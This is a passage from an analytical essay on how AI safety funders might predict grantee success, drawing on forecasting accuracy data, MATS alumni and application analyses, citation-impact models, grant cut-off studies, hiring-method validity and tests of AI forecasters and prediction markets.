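Prieto measured overall accuracy with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Always answering 50 percent would have scored 0.25, and the staff scored 0.217. Untrained first-year participants in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, scored about 0.21 on different questions.

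The staff did only a little better than 0.25 because their forecasts had low *resolution*, meaning that events they rated likely didn't happen much more often than events they rated unlikely. Prieto puts the resolution at 0.037 out of a possible 0.25, or 15 percent of the variation in outcomes, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.38.

That figure covers predictions about many kinds of events, some much more likely than others. An investigator who knows that most grantees manage to hire staff, and that few campaigns change a law, will have some resolution even if they can't tell a good grantee from a bad one. The figure is therefore not comparable to the validity of a funder's scores in the earlier example of 100 applicants, where a validity that high would more than double the value of the portfolio.

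A few of Prieto's examples suggest a better test. One investigator gave a 75 percent chance that a trusted expert would consider the grantee's work "very good" after two years. If investigators made a forecast like this for every alignment grant, and experts who hadn't seen the forecasts rated the work, the foundation could measure how well its staff distinguish stronger grantees from weaker ones. Another example, an 80 percent chance that the foundation would want to renew the grant, is less useful because the forecaster helps decide whether to renew it.

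The published accuracy may be too high or too low. The person who made a prediction usually also scored it, and may have given themselves the benefit of the doubt. Another 487 predictions were overdue for scoring, many because staff were waiting until the grant came up for renewal. On the other hand, investigators typically spent only seconds or minutes on a forecast. Prieto thinks they could improve with more effort, but isn't sure it would be worth the time.

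### Training programmes as a signal

Several founders went through a training programme before they started an organization, so a funder might treat attendance as an early signal. Alumni would be more promising whether the programme made people better or simply admitted good ones. The difference matters to someone deciding whether to fund the programme itself, but the published evidence mostly doesn't separate the two effects.

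AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into small research teams with a mentor for a few weeks. When the camp was nearly out of money, its organizers commissioned an assessment from the consultancy Arb Research, which estimated that 5 to 10 percent of participants plausibly become AI safety researchers. The camp used a preliminary figure of $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher in its fundraising. Holton and Yagudin (2024), in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, acknowledge that participants were already interested in the subject, so some might have entered the field without the camp. They also disclose that Arb's directors are alumni of the camp and that the organizers could comment before publication.

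In 2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 of them (46 percent) replied. Of those, 78 percent were working on alignment, more than a third of them independently rather than in a job. The share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36 percent, if none of the non-respondents worked on alignment, to 90 percent, if all of them did. Three in ten respondents said they would have attended without a stipend, which suggests that many were determined to enter the field anyway.

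In a 2025 survey, MATS (2026) asked alumni how the programme had helped them. The most common answer was better research or technical skills, with 32 mentions. A stronger résumé got 30, professional connections 24 and a mentor's reference 21. So by the alumni's own account, MATS helped partly by making them look better to employers and funders. MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to answer the survey.

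Training programmes could estimate their effect by comparing trainees with applicants who narrowly missed a place. An outside evaluator who checked 17 AI safety training programmes in 2026 found that none had published a comparison with rejected applicants, although they hold the scores and contact details needed to make one. Kidd objected to a variant in which a programme would choose by lottery among its best applicants, because mentors volunteer their time and insist on picking the people they work with. A comparison of past applicants would avoid that problem, but others pointed out that it would measure the benefit to borderline trainees, while most of a programme's value may come from two or three outstanding ones.

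### What applications to MATS predicted

MATS has tested whether anything in its trainees' applications predicts how they perform. Its data cover several hundred trainees, a much larger sample than any study of alignment organizations can have.

The clearest result is that fellows' scores on a standard coding test were essentially unrelated to the ratings that mentors later gave them. MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* (2026) reports correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02 in three successive cohorts. Yet admitted applicants had scored higher than rejected ones in about 70 to 78 percent of comparisons. MATS concluded that it should give the test less weight or drop it.

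That conclusion may be too strong. MATS used the test to select participants, so, as with grants, the narrower range of scores among those admitted and the other strengths of low scorers who got in can hide a signal that is useful across all applicants. The result does show that among people who have passed a demanding selection, a better coding score is no reason to expect better research.

Another analysis, MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* (2026), found that a combination of features, including education, technical skills and, for the later cohorts, reviewers' scores, accounted for 8, 34 and 26 percent of the variation in mentors' ratings in three cohorts. These figures overstate how well the features predict ratings, because each cohort had only 55 to 67 fellows with complete data. In samples that small, random numbers would appear to explain about as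 much of the variation as the real features did for the first cohort, and between 11 and 17 percent for the other two.

The ratings have weaknesses. According to MATS (2026), mentors rated fellows on four qualities, but a single overall impression accounted for 60 to 70 percent of the variation. Average ratings also stayed almost the same from cohort to cohort, even as MATS changed how it selected people. The changes may have made no difference, or mentors may compare each fellow with their other current fellows rather than with earlier ones.

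Publications are a more independent outcome measure. MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* (2026) reports that application features could distinguish fellows who later published from those who didn't about 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This figure is probably too high as well, because MATS tested the predictions on the same people it had used to make them. In the two most recent cohorts, the best predictor was the applicant's earlier publication record. That agrees with Sempere's observation about experience and has the same limitation, since people who published before MATS might well have published again without it.

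*Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* also provides a little evidence on experts' personal impressions. It includes a senior researcher's first and later ratings of 60 junior researchers on a ten-point scale. The average rating barely changed, but individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points. The two who turned out strongest had first been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". How well the first ratings predicted the later ones depends on how much ratings varied between researchers. If the standard deviation was 2 points both times, the correlation would be 0.77, but if it was 1 point, the correlation would be only 0.06.

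The essay also describes researchers who did well after discouraging starts. Beth Barnes had a failed research internship, lost the support of two managers and nearly panicked over a practice coding interview. She went on to lead the evaluations project that became METR, one of the best-known organizations that test AI models. Such stories show that a bad early signal can be wrong, but not how often, because the essay doesn't include people who got the same signals and left the field.

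### The dispute over grantmakers' records

Hazell writes that AI safety grantmakers have a strong record of starting organizations and careers that would not otherwise have existed. The main public example is MATS. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger reports that MATS now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 people, and admits 4 to 7 percent of applicants. He adds that, according to MATS, more than 80 percent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

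Berger adds that many of the foundation's most important grantees "didn't start off looking that way at all". This is a good argument for making many small early grants, since the foundation can afford to lose $250,000 on a mistake, and the success of MATS justified the risk. But if the future successes looked much like everyone else, the foundation can't have known which they were. It may have done well mostly because it was willing to fund unproven people when hardly anyone else would.

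Some of the evidence that could settle this is private. Hazell can't describe the sensitive successes, and Kidd says Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times without publishing the results. In the same discussion, other readers asked the foundation to release its analyses of grants above $10 million, and someone who works in global health called the field's standards of evaluation close to neglectful.

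Critics also argue that grantmakers draw on too narrow a network. One critic, who had led an advocacy group called the Center for AI Policy, looked up the AI safety staff of five major funders and found nobody with grantmaking experience outside the effective altruism movement, where much of AI safety funding began. The critic also complained that these funders, unlike many traditional foundations, don't score applications against written criteria. The critic had a personal stake, having never been told what results the group's donors expected. Grantmaking experience elsewhere might not help much, since medical research agencies predict results poorly despite formal scores and decades of practice. Written criteria would at least let someone check later which ones had been informative.

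The funders have also had close ties to one another. In 2023, EA Funds announced that it would separate from Open Philanthropy, whose staff included the chairs of both the Long-Term Future Fund and a sister fund. Open Philanthropy had provided about 45 percent of the Long-Term Future Fund's money the year before. If Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund both backed a group, the second grant was therefore not fully independent evidence of the group's promise.

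Defenders can reply that grantmakers learn things through their networks that don't appear in applications, as Hubinger did about Hoogland. Manifund presents regranting as a partial answer to the criticism, because each grantmaker's view is limited and more part-time grantmakers will see more. It has deliberately given budgets to some people with few connections. But its regrantors still tend to fund people they know, so regranting adds networks without doing much for applicants who don't belong to any.

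The MATS data weakly suggest that, among admitted applicants, a recommendation from inside the field added little to the rest of their applications. A reference from someone at an AI safety organization predicted admission better than any other kind of reference. But it was only modestly related to mentors' later ratings, and that relationship mostly disappeared once MATS took the rest of the application into account. The sample was small, and because it included only people who got in, the references may still have helped to screen out weak applicants.

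## Do the records of founders and teams predict their later research?

Sempere's review and the MATS data suggest that people who have already done similar work do better afterward, but the samples are small. Studies of scientific careers cover thousands of people, and in some of them researchers try to separate lasting ability from luck and from the advantages of early success.

### How many papers it takes to judge a scientist

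Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, studied scientists in seven disciplines and counted the citations each paper received in its first ten years. In their model, this number is

citations = Q × p

*Q* is a personal factor that stays the same throughout a scientist's career. Luck, *p*, differs for each paper and covers anything that makes one of a scientist's papers more successful than another, such as how promising the topic turned out to be.

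Suppose scientist A has a Q of 4 and scientist B has a Q of 2. If A's first paper has a p of 3 and B's has a p of 10, A gets 12 citations and B gets 20, so a funder who compared only these papers would prefer the wrong person. Such mistakes are common because luck, p, varies much more than Q. Sinatra and colleagues estimate that the logarithm of p has a variance of 0.93 and the logarithm of Q a variance of 0.21. On these estimates, a paper by A would get more citations than a paper by B 69 percent of the time. If the funder instead compared the average log-citations of five papers each, A would have the higher average 87 percent of the time, and with ten papers each, 95 percent.

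If the model is right, we can use the same variances to estimate how well a record of a given length predicts later work. The table gives correlations, using the logarithms of Q and of citations.

| Papers in the record | With Q | With the next paper | With the average of the next ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| 30 | 0.93 | 0.40 | 0.78 |

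Since Q stays constant and luck doesn't depend on the order of the papers, each of a scientist's papers is equally likely to be their most cited. Sinatra and colleagues call this the *random-impact rule*. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, while John Fenn published his prize-winning work after Yale had forced him to retire. Scientists rarely publish their most-cited paper more than 20 years into their career, but under the rule, this follows from how many papers they publish at each stage.

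By the same rule, a founder who has published 30 papers and will publish ten more has a 10 in 40 chance of beating their best so far. Sinatra and colleagues found no difference between the citations of papers published before and after a scientist's most-cited one, so a recent highly cited paper isn't a sign that the founder is improving.

### Is Q a measure of ability?

A scientist's papers could also do consistently well because the scientist is already famous. Simkin (2021), in *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, simulated 1,000 equally talented scientists with 25 papers each. The simulated scientists copied citations from recent papers, and were more likely to copy a citation if it was to a scientist who already had many. In over half of the runs, at least one scientist wrote three or more of the 25 most-cited papers. The chance would be 0.2 percent if citations were spread at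 random. Simkin also found that Sinatra and colleagues had miscalculated the predictions of a rival model without Q, which made Q look more necessary than it was.

This shows only that citation patterns like these can arise without talent, not that talent is unimportant. In *Success in creative careers depends little on product quality* (2020), Simkin argued that a high Q probably reflects skill at marketing more than skill at producing good work. If he is right, a funder who chose researchers by Q to reduce the risks of AI would be paying for fame. Q would still help predict citations, because a famous scientist's next paper will probably get many of them.

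Later studies also found exceptions to a constant Q. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) concludes that Q explains differences between scientists, but not how one scientist's impact changes over a career. *Scientific elite revisited* (2020) found that Nobel laureates' three most-cited papers came closer together than chance would predict. In *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024), the random-impact rule held in every sample except the one that followed faculty through the years around tenure. These findings are a reason to give recent papers somewhat more weight than old ones, and to be less confident in predictions about anyone whose job and incentives are about to change, such as a founder.

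### Forecasts of whole careers

Some forecasts of scientific careers look much more accurate than they are. *Auditing automated research assessment* (2026) describes a simple formula from 2012 that accounted for 67 percent of the variation in neuroscientists' *h-index* five years later. A scientist has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each. The h-index can't fall, so a forecast can look accurate because of work the scientist has already done. The review *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) attributes most of the apparent accuracy of such forecasts to this. It also describes an analysis of 762 scientists in which the errors were substantially larger for junior researchers, whose careers funders most need help predicting.

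A fairer test is to predict work that doesn't exist yet. *Capability-Aware Early-Stage Research Idea Evaluation* (2026) predicted how reviewers at leading AI conferences would rate a paper, and whether they would accept it, using only the research idea and information about the paper's authors. Including the authors' past output made the predictions more accurate. Funders face a similar task, though experienced authors may do well partly because they know how to write for reviewers.

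### What an earlier grant shows

Founders' CVs also list earlier grants, which may reflect merit or just luck. One way to separate the two is to compare applicants just above and just below a funding cut-off, as Howell did with energy start-ups. Any later difference between the groups should come from the grant.

*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compares applicants who narrowly won or narrowly lost a €250,000 Dutch grant for recent PhDs. Of the narrow winners, 26 percent later won a mid-career grant, compared with 10 percent of the narrow losers. After eight years, the narrow winners had received about €180,000 more in later grants. Publications and citations did not jump at the funding cut-off, so better research probably doesn't explain the gap.

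Part of the explanation is that the losers were less likely to apply for the mid-career grant: 40 percent of them did, compared with 59 percent of the winners. Among those who applied, 44 percent of the winners and 25 percent of the losers succeeded. Reviewers may have favored people who already had a grant, or the first grant may have given the winners time to write better proposals.

Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis with 109,624 applications to six funders in Europe and North America and found a much smaller effect. Across all applicants, 26 percent of early winners later won another grant, compared with 15 percent of early losers. Near the cut-off, the figures were 20 and 18 percent. Most of the overall gap therefore comes from other differences between winners and losers, so an earlier grant seems to be a sign of merit. But if a founder only just won the grant,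 it is little evidence of their merit.

*Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (Stavropoulou and Viney, 2026) compared 408 winners of early-career awards from Britain's Medical Research Council with 406 unsuccessful finalists. The winners raised more research income afterward, but overall they didn't publish more or receive more citations. Women who won did receive more citations than women who lost. The study adjusted for age, earlier publications and other recorded differences instead of using a cut-off, so unrecorded differences could have affected the results.

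### Does failure make scientists better?

*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared 561 junior scientists who narrowly won a major NIH grant with 623 who narrowly missed one. Over the next five years, 16.1 percent of the near-miss group's papers were among the 5 percent most cited in their field and year, compared with 13.3 percent of the winners' papers.

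However, these figures cover only scientists who later applied for or received NIH grants. A near miss raised the chance of disappearing from the NIH system by about 12.6 percentage points. If the weaker scientists left, those who remained would look better even if rejection hadn't improved their work. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing winners with few highly cited papers until the same share of each group remained. The near-miss group still did better, so the researchers concluded that the setback itself had probably improved people's work.

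This test equalizes the number of people who leave each group, but the leavers can still differ in ability. Suppose both groups have 50 strong scientists, with 18 percent of their papers highly cited, and 50 weaker ones, with 9 percent. Twenty winners leave for unrelated reasons, ten of them strong and ten weak, while 31 near-miss scientists leave, all of them weak. The remaining near-miss scientists then have 15.5 percent of their papers highly cited. Removing another 11 weak winners makes the groups equal in size but raises the winners' rate only to 14.2 percent, so the near-miss group still looks better even though nobody in it has improved.

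Traag and colleagues raised the same objection. They found that winners and losers near the cut-off received similar citations when the comparison included people who never applied again. Among those who reapplied, the losers received more citations, but a referee for *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* pointed out that one of the six funders seemed to account for this. A narrow rejection shouldn't count against a founder, but there is little reason to treat it as a good sign.

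### New teams and small teams

Founders' individual records don't show how well they will work together. Some founders may never have worked together before, which isn't necessarily a disadvantage. *The critical role of fresh teams in creating original and multi-disciplinary research* (Zeng, Fan and colleagues, 2020) found that teams whose members hadn't collaborated before tended to produce papers that were more original and influenced more disciplines. The association was stronger in larger teams. But such data include only teams that finished a paper, so they leave out new teams that fell apart first, which a funder would also have to pay for.

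The evidence on team size is in dispute. Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, used data on more than 50 million teams and concluded that small teams tend to introduce new ideas while large teams develop existing ones. *Nature* published the study in 2019. It relies on the *disruption index*:

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. If F is 6, B is 2 and R is 2, then D is 0.4, and the paper counts as disruptive because most of the later papers that cite it cite none of its references.

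Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, argue that the disruption index penalizes long reference lists. When a paper cites more work, later authors are more likely to cite some of the same work, and large teams cite more. When Huang and Xie randomly deleted references until teams of every size had lists of similar length, disruption rose with team size. They also proposed an index that compares a paper with one reference at a time and averages the results. On this index, which also runs from −1 to 1, the average score rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more.

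*Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (Lin, Yang and Wu, 2026), a reply by the original paper's first author and two colleagues, argues that the new index is the biased one. For example, a Nobel-winning paper from 1995 extended another team's discovery of a new state of matter from rubidium to sodium. It scores −0.55 on the old index but +0.61 on the new one, because it has many obscure references that few later authors cited. Lin and colleagues also found that among papers with equally long reference lists, those by larger teams were still more likely to be in the 5 percent that most strongly develop earlier work.

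The new index distinguishes prize-winning papers from ordinary ones very well, but it may do so partly by measuring fame. Under Lin and colleagues' formula, a paper's score approaches 1 as it gains citations from papers that don't also cite its references. Lin and colleagues' own result doesn't settle the matter either, since large teams could produce more of both extremes.

This evidence is a poor basis for funders to choose an organization's size, because the studies count a paper's authors, not an institute's staff. Resolution could divide 80 people into teams of four. The index may be more useful for judging a founder's record. *Quantifying the dynamics of peak innovation in scientific careers* (2023) found that the most disruptive papers by computer scientists and physicists, unlike their most-cited papers, don't come at random points in their careers.

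### Interviews, work samples and years of experience

Funders can also assess founders directly, as employers do with job applicants. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) re-examined decades of research on how well hiring methods predict job performance. Earlier reviewers had made much too large a correction for range restriction, because they treated everyone in the data as having been hired using the method under study. About 80 percent of the studies tested current employees, who had almost never been hired that way.

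The table shows some of the revised estimates, including the level validity would exceed in about nine out of ten workplaces. The last column applies these estimates to the earlier example of 100 applicants with σ = 1.5, as if they held for research value too.

| Method | Validity, 1998 estimate | Validity, 2022 estimate | Exceeded in 9 of 10 workplaces | Gain over a lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
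| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 2.6 times |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 2.5 times |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 2.2 times |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 1.6 times |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 | 1.2 times |

In a *structured interview*, every candidate answers the same questions and the interviewers score the answers on a fixed scale. In a *work sample*, the candidate does a piece of the job. Structured interviews predict job performance better on average, but work samples are more consistent across workplaces, so their ranking could easily be different for research.

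*Revisiting predictor criterion construct congruence* (2023), a reply to this work, points out that an interview is a method that interviewers can use to measure almost anything. Asking every founder the same questions won't give a funder a validity of 0.42 unless the questions are about things that matter for the work. For example, each founder could describe a research direction they abandoned and what convinced them to drop it, and two grantmakers could score the answers separately. A pitch meeting in which every founder gets different questions is closer to an unstructured interview.

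The low figure for years of experience is consistent with Sempere's observation about experienced grantees, because Sempere considered whether people had done the *same kind* of work, while a count of years gives all experience in a job equal weight. A founder who has spent two years on interpretability may be better prepared to lead an interpretability group than someone with 20 years in another part of machine learning.

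### A trial project for a research group

The closest thing to a work sample for a new organization is a short paid project that the founders do together before the funder decides on the main grant. Six weeks' pay for two people at $150,000 a year each comes to about $35,000. Trying out 20 teams would cost about $700,000, less than half a percent of Resolution's grant.

A six-week project probably won't produce an important result, and if it does, the team may have been lucky. In Sinatra and colleagues' model, one paper correlates at only 0.18 with the next. The funder should therefore score decisions that depend less on luck. It could give every team the same published alignment result and ask them to check it, decide whether it is worth extending and design an experiment that could prove them wrong. Assessors who don't know the teams' names could then judge whether each team found the real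 weaknesses and changed its mind when the evidence required it. Two small tasks would be better than one large one, because a team may already know the answer to one.

The trial project should also resemble the work the organization will do. A group that plans to prove theorems over several years might do badly on a six-week experiment and still be excellent. It might be better to ask that group to break a large problem into smaller ones and explain to another mathematician which should come first. Even then, a trial with two founders can't show whether they could manage 40 people.

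The funder would also need to check whether trial scores predict the quality of later research, for example by funding a few teams with middling scores as well as the top scorers and comparing their later work.

### Short records, borrowed records and AI agents

Many founders in alignment have only a few papers. A record of three papers has a correlation of 0.64 with Q even if the model is right, and the correlation could be lower in practice because the first few papers often come from a supervisor's project. Joint papers don't show who had the ideas, so a funder would need to ask the co-authors.

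Founders from other fields have longer records, but Sinatra and colleagues didn't test whether a high Q in cryptography or pure mathematics carries over to alignment. The part of Q that reflects good judgment about problems might carry over better than a reputation among cryptographers. Citations are also a poor way to judge mathematicians. Simkin found only 6 of 22 winners of the Abel Prize, one of the highest honors in mathematics, on a list of the 100,000 most-cited scientists. Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, wasn't on it. Six is still far more than chance would produce, since the list includes less than 1 percent of mathematicians. But a funder who judged someone like Daniel Murfet by citations could badly underrate them, and would do better to ask other mathematicians about that person's best two or three papers.

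AI agents make old records harder to interpret, because they now do part of the research. Being a fast, careful programmer may be less of an advantage when every group can use agents for that, while people with good ideas but little help may now get much more done. Agents also make it easier to produce many papers. In Sinatra and colleagues' model, if a scientist wrote 100 papers instead of 10, their most-cited paper would typically have about 2.5 times as many citations, even if they were no better at research. Funders should therefore be careful about comparing records from 2020 and 2026 by their length or biggest success.

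A funder can account for agents more easily in a trial project, by giving every team the same budget for them and logging how each team uses them. The funder could then see from the log who chose the questions and whether anyone noticed when an agent's result was wrong.

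## Can forecasters, prediction markets or AI models do better?

Instead of relying on their own forecasts, funders could ask specialist forecasters, open a market where people bet on the outcome, or ask an AI model. But all of these need a question that someone can eventually settle, and most hopes about a research group are too vague for that.

### Turning a hope into a question

Transluce's supporters hope its software will help AI developers find dangerous behaviour in their models. To forecast this, a funder has to name an outcome, set a date and decide in advance what evidence will count. In *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants*, FutureSearch asked whether two leading AI developers or government AI safety institutes would document their use of Transluce's tools in official model evaluations by the end of 2028. The use has to occur after August 1, 2026, and a passing citation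 doesn't count.

The funder also needs to know the probability of the outcome with the grant and without it. The difference is the grant's expected effect. The success rate of funded groups can't supply these probabilities, because it partly reflects how funders chose those groups. The forecaster should instead consider how the same group would do with and without this funder's money, allowing for other funders who might fund the group instead.

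Public records would miss some valuable results, such as a proof that a popular safety method can't work. *Potentially great ways forecasting can improve the longterm* suggests forecasting what later evaluators will say about a project. For a theory group, forecasters could predict whether at least three of five named mathematicians will judge, in 2029, that the group has proved something new about the kind of networks developers use. The mathematicians' judgment is closer to research value than a count of official mentions, but someone has to pay them to read the papers.

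Once the date has passed, the funder can calculate the forecast's Brier score, the squared error that Prieto used to assess Open Philanthropy's forecasts. A forecast of 31 percent scores (1 − 0.31)² = 0.48 if the event happens and 0.31² = 0.10 if it doesn't. One score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because even a good forecaster will sometimes give a low probability to something that happens.

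### Eighteen proposals for $57

In its August 2026 case study, FutureSearch had its AI forecaster estimate such probabilities for 18 open AI safety proposals. It made three forecasts per proposal, assuming donors gave nothing, part of the amount requested or the full amount. The 54 forecasts cost $57, or about $3 per proposal, although the forecaster ran an average of 78 searches for each. FutureSearch also asked Claude Code, a general AI agent, three of the questions.

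| Outcome by the end of 2028 | No donation | Part | Full | Claude Code, no donation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, an advocacy group, has 250 parliamentarians from outside the US on its public statements | 39% | 54% ($250,000) | 70% ($1 million) | 55% |
| Two developers or institutes document their use of Transluce's tools | 21% | 25% ($500,000) | 31% ($1.96 million) | 25% |
| One recognized body uses or cites GPAI Policy Lab's work on proving how a model was trained | 11% | 16% ($250,000) | 27% ($2.47 million) | 28% |

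If the forecasts are right, fully funding Transluce would raise its chance of success by 10 percentage points. To justify the full grant, a donor who cared only about this outcome would have to value it at $19.6 million or more. The smaller grant is better value, because the first $500,000 adds 4 of those points at $125,000 each, while the remaining $1.46 million adds 6 at about $243,000 each.

However, FutureSearch expects the money to help mainly by letting Transluce campaign for developers to disclose which tools they use. Much of the 10-point gain would therefore come from making existing private use public. Disclosure would make Transluce's influence easier to see without necessarily making any AI system safer.

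For GPAI Policy Lab, Claude Code's forecast without the donation was higher than FutureSearch's forecast with full funding. Claude Code found that the lab's chief executive sits on a scientific panel advising on the EU's AI Act, and that enforcement of the Act's rules for general-purpose models had just begun. FutureSearch's forecaster missed both facts and put more weight on the technical difficulty and on how little time would remain after the lab finished its prototypes. On ControlAI, Claude Code made the worse mistake by accepting the group's own count of its supporters. A funder who used only one of these tools wouldn't have known how much the forecast depended on which pages the tool happened to find.

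FutureSearch says the forecasts won't resolve until the end of 2028. If nobody takes up GPAI Policy Lab's work, FutureSearch's forecast of 11 percent will score 0.01 and Claude Code's 28 percent will score 0.08. If somebody does, they will score 0.79 and 0.52. Even all 18 outcomes together will be a weak test. The forecasts that assume no donation imply about six successes, but would be consistent with anything from three to nine.

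The outcomes also differ in difficulty. FutureSearch gives the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism a 78 percent chance of having its journalism cited in two government proceedings, and PauseAI US a 7 percent chance of getting ten members of Congress to sign a letter. This doesn't mean Tarbell is the better organization. As with Open Philanthropy's internal forecasts, a forecaster could score well just by knowing which kinds of events are common. A funder who wants to compare applicants should ask the same question about groups doing similar work.

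FutureSearch sells the forecasting tool, chose the questions and ran the comparison with Claude Code. It says it checked that every proposal was still open, but the list includes Timaeus, which, according to FutureSearch's own rationale, had merged into Resolution and was no longer a separate group short of money. The forecaster took this into account and estimated that a $589,000 donation would raise the chance of success by only 3 percentage points.

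### Betting on research

In a *prediction market*, people trade contracts that pay, for example, $1 if an event happens. A price of 70 cents implies a probability of about 70 percent, and anyone who thinks the price is wrong can try to profit by trading.

Marcus Munafò and colleagues tested prediction markets on the assessment that helps decide how much research money British universities get. *Using prediction markets to forecast research evaluations* (2015) reports markets on the 2014 results of 33 chemistry departments. The market forecasts broadly matched the official results, which suggests that a market could provide similar information more cheaply. But the traders could look up each department's result in the previous assessment and what it had published since.

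Markets can also predict whether a published finding will hold up when other researchers repeat the experiment. Michael Gordon, Domenico Viganola and colleagues pooled four projects that tested this in *Predicting replicability* (2021). The markets were right about 73 percent of 103 findings in the social and behavioural sciences, about half of which replicated. Market prices had a correlation of 0.58 with the replication outcomes. Surveys of experts did almost as well, at 0.56, so a funder could probably get most of the benefit by asking experts for probabilities and averaging them.

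A correlation of 0.58 would make a funder's choices far better than a lottery. But the traders had a finished paper to read, and the strength of its statistical evidence was a useful clue, whereas a new alignment organization has no results to examine. Replications also give a definite answer fairly soon, while traders betting on a new institute might have to leave their money in the market for years.

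A market on grants also has to refund every trade if the funder doesn't make the grant, because the funder wants to know what would happen if it did. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives these refunds as one reason prediction markets have been slow to try conditional questions. Replication markets also didn't decide who got funded. If a market did, an applicant might be willing to lose $5,000 buying contracts on their own success to win a $2 million grant. Other traders could profit by correcting the price, but few people in such a small field are both knowledgeable and independent.

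### Can a model tell which research idea will work?

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI can predict the results of experiments. They gave models two research ideas, such as two methods of getting around a chatbot's safeguards, and asked which would do better on a set of benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of ideas from published papers and let it search older literature. It then picked the better idea in 77 percent of 1,585 new pairs, each with at least one idea published after the model's original training data ended.

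Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 was right about 52 percent of the time, which may be better than chance. The researchers showed it each pair in both orders and counted inconsistent answers as wrong, so a model that made a new random guess each time would be right only 25 percent of the time. They nevertheless describe the 52 percent result as no better than guessing.

Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 experts and had five of them judge each of 45 pairs. The experts' majority vote was right for 22 pairs and the trained model for 29, a difference that could be due to chance. Individual experts agreed with the majority 75 percent of the time, compared with the 69 percent expected if all five had tossed coins. The most realistic test used 33 pairs based on unpublished projects. The model got 21 right, and someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in twelve.

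*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) describes a much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, that reached the same accuracy on a similar task. It chose correctly in 77.1 percent of 869 pairs, compared with 61.1 percent for GPT-5. However, the test ideas came from the same benchmark rankings and years as the training ideas, so the model could have learned which kinds of methods tended to win. Mule and colleagues also left out pairs with nearly equal results, which are the hardest to predict. They report that the model's skill carried over to newer papers from other fields.

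A tool like this could help assess a group that plans to compare specific methods on existing benchmarks. It can't show whether a benchmark matters for safety, or whether a group will come up with better ideas after it starts. It also needs thousands of past comparisons to learn from, and there aren't thousands of alignment organizations with known results.

### How ratings change once somebody does the research

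The unpublished projects in Wen and colleagues' test came from *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), a study in which 43 researchers each carried out a randomly assigned idea for improving language models through better prompts. Experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the other 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each project. Reviewers then rated the finished work without knowing where the idea had come from.

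| Average rating out of 10 | Before the research | After the research |
|---|---|---|
| Human ideas, effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| AI ideas, effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Human ideas, overall | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| AI ideas, overall | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas lost their lead and ended up slightly behind the human ideas, but with so few projects, that gap could be chance. Regression to the mean can't explain why the AI ideas' scores fell more, because the study assigned ideas at random instead of picking those with high scores.

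When reviewers had only the idea to judge, they often assumed that the experiments would work and paid little attention to their design. Some AI ideas also called for more work than one person could do. A reviewer was impressed by one plan to have native speakers of several languages rate the model's answers. The researcher who carried it out used an AI model to rate them instead, and another reviewer criticized the lack of human ratings. Researchers replaced a planned human evaluation like this in six AI ideas, but when Si and colleagues excluded those six, the AI ideas' ratings still fell significantly more than the human ideas' ratings.

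Reviewers' scores before and after the research correlated only weakly for most of the qualities they rated. The AI-generated ideas that most excited reviewers beforehand tended to excite reviewers less after the research was done. This is discouraging for anyone judging written plans, but it doesn't show that such judgments are worthless. With 24 ideas, a correlation can easily be off by 0.4 in either direction, and disagreement among reviewers also weakens correlations. The projects were also small, and newer models may propose more practical ideas than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did.

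Applicants can now use AI to write an exciting plan in minutes, so funders should probably give less weight to how exciting a plan sounds. They could ask what the group would do if its most expensive experiment proved impractical, or have a specialist look for flaws in the design before anyone scores how promising the idea is.

### Founders the model has already heard of

Other researchers have tested AI models on people instead of ideas. In *VCBench*, Chen, Ternasky and colleagues (2025) gave nine models the education and career histories of 9,000 American start-up founders, with identifying details removed. Nine percent of the founders had succeeded, meaning that their company was later worth, or had raised, more than $500 million. Of the founders GPT-4o picked, 29 percent had succeeded, 3.2 times the average rate, but it picked only 16 percent of all the successful founders.

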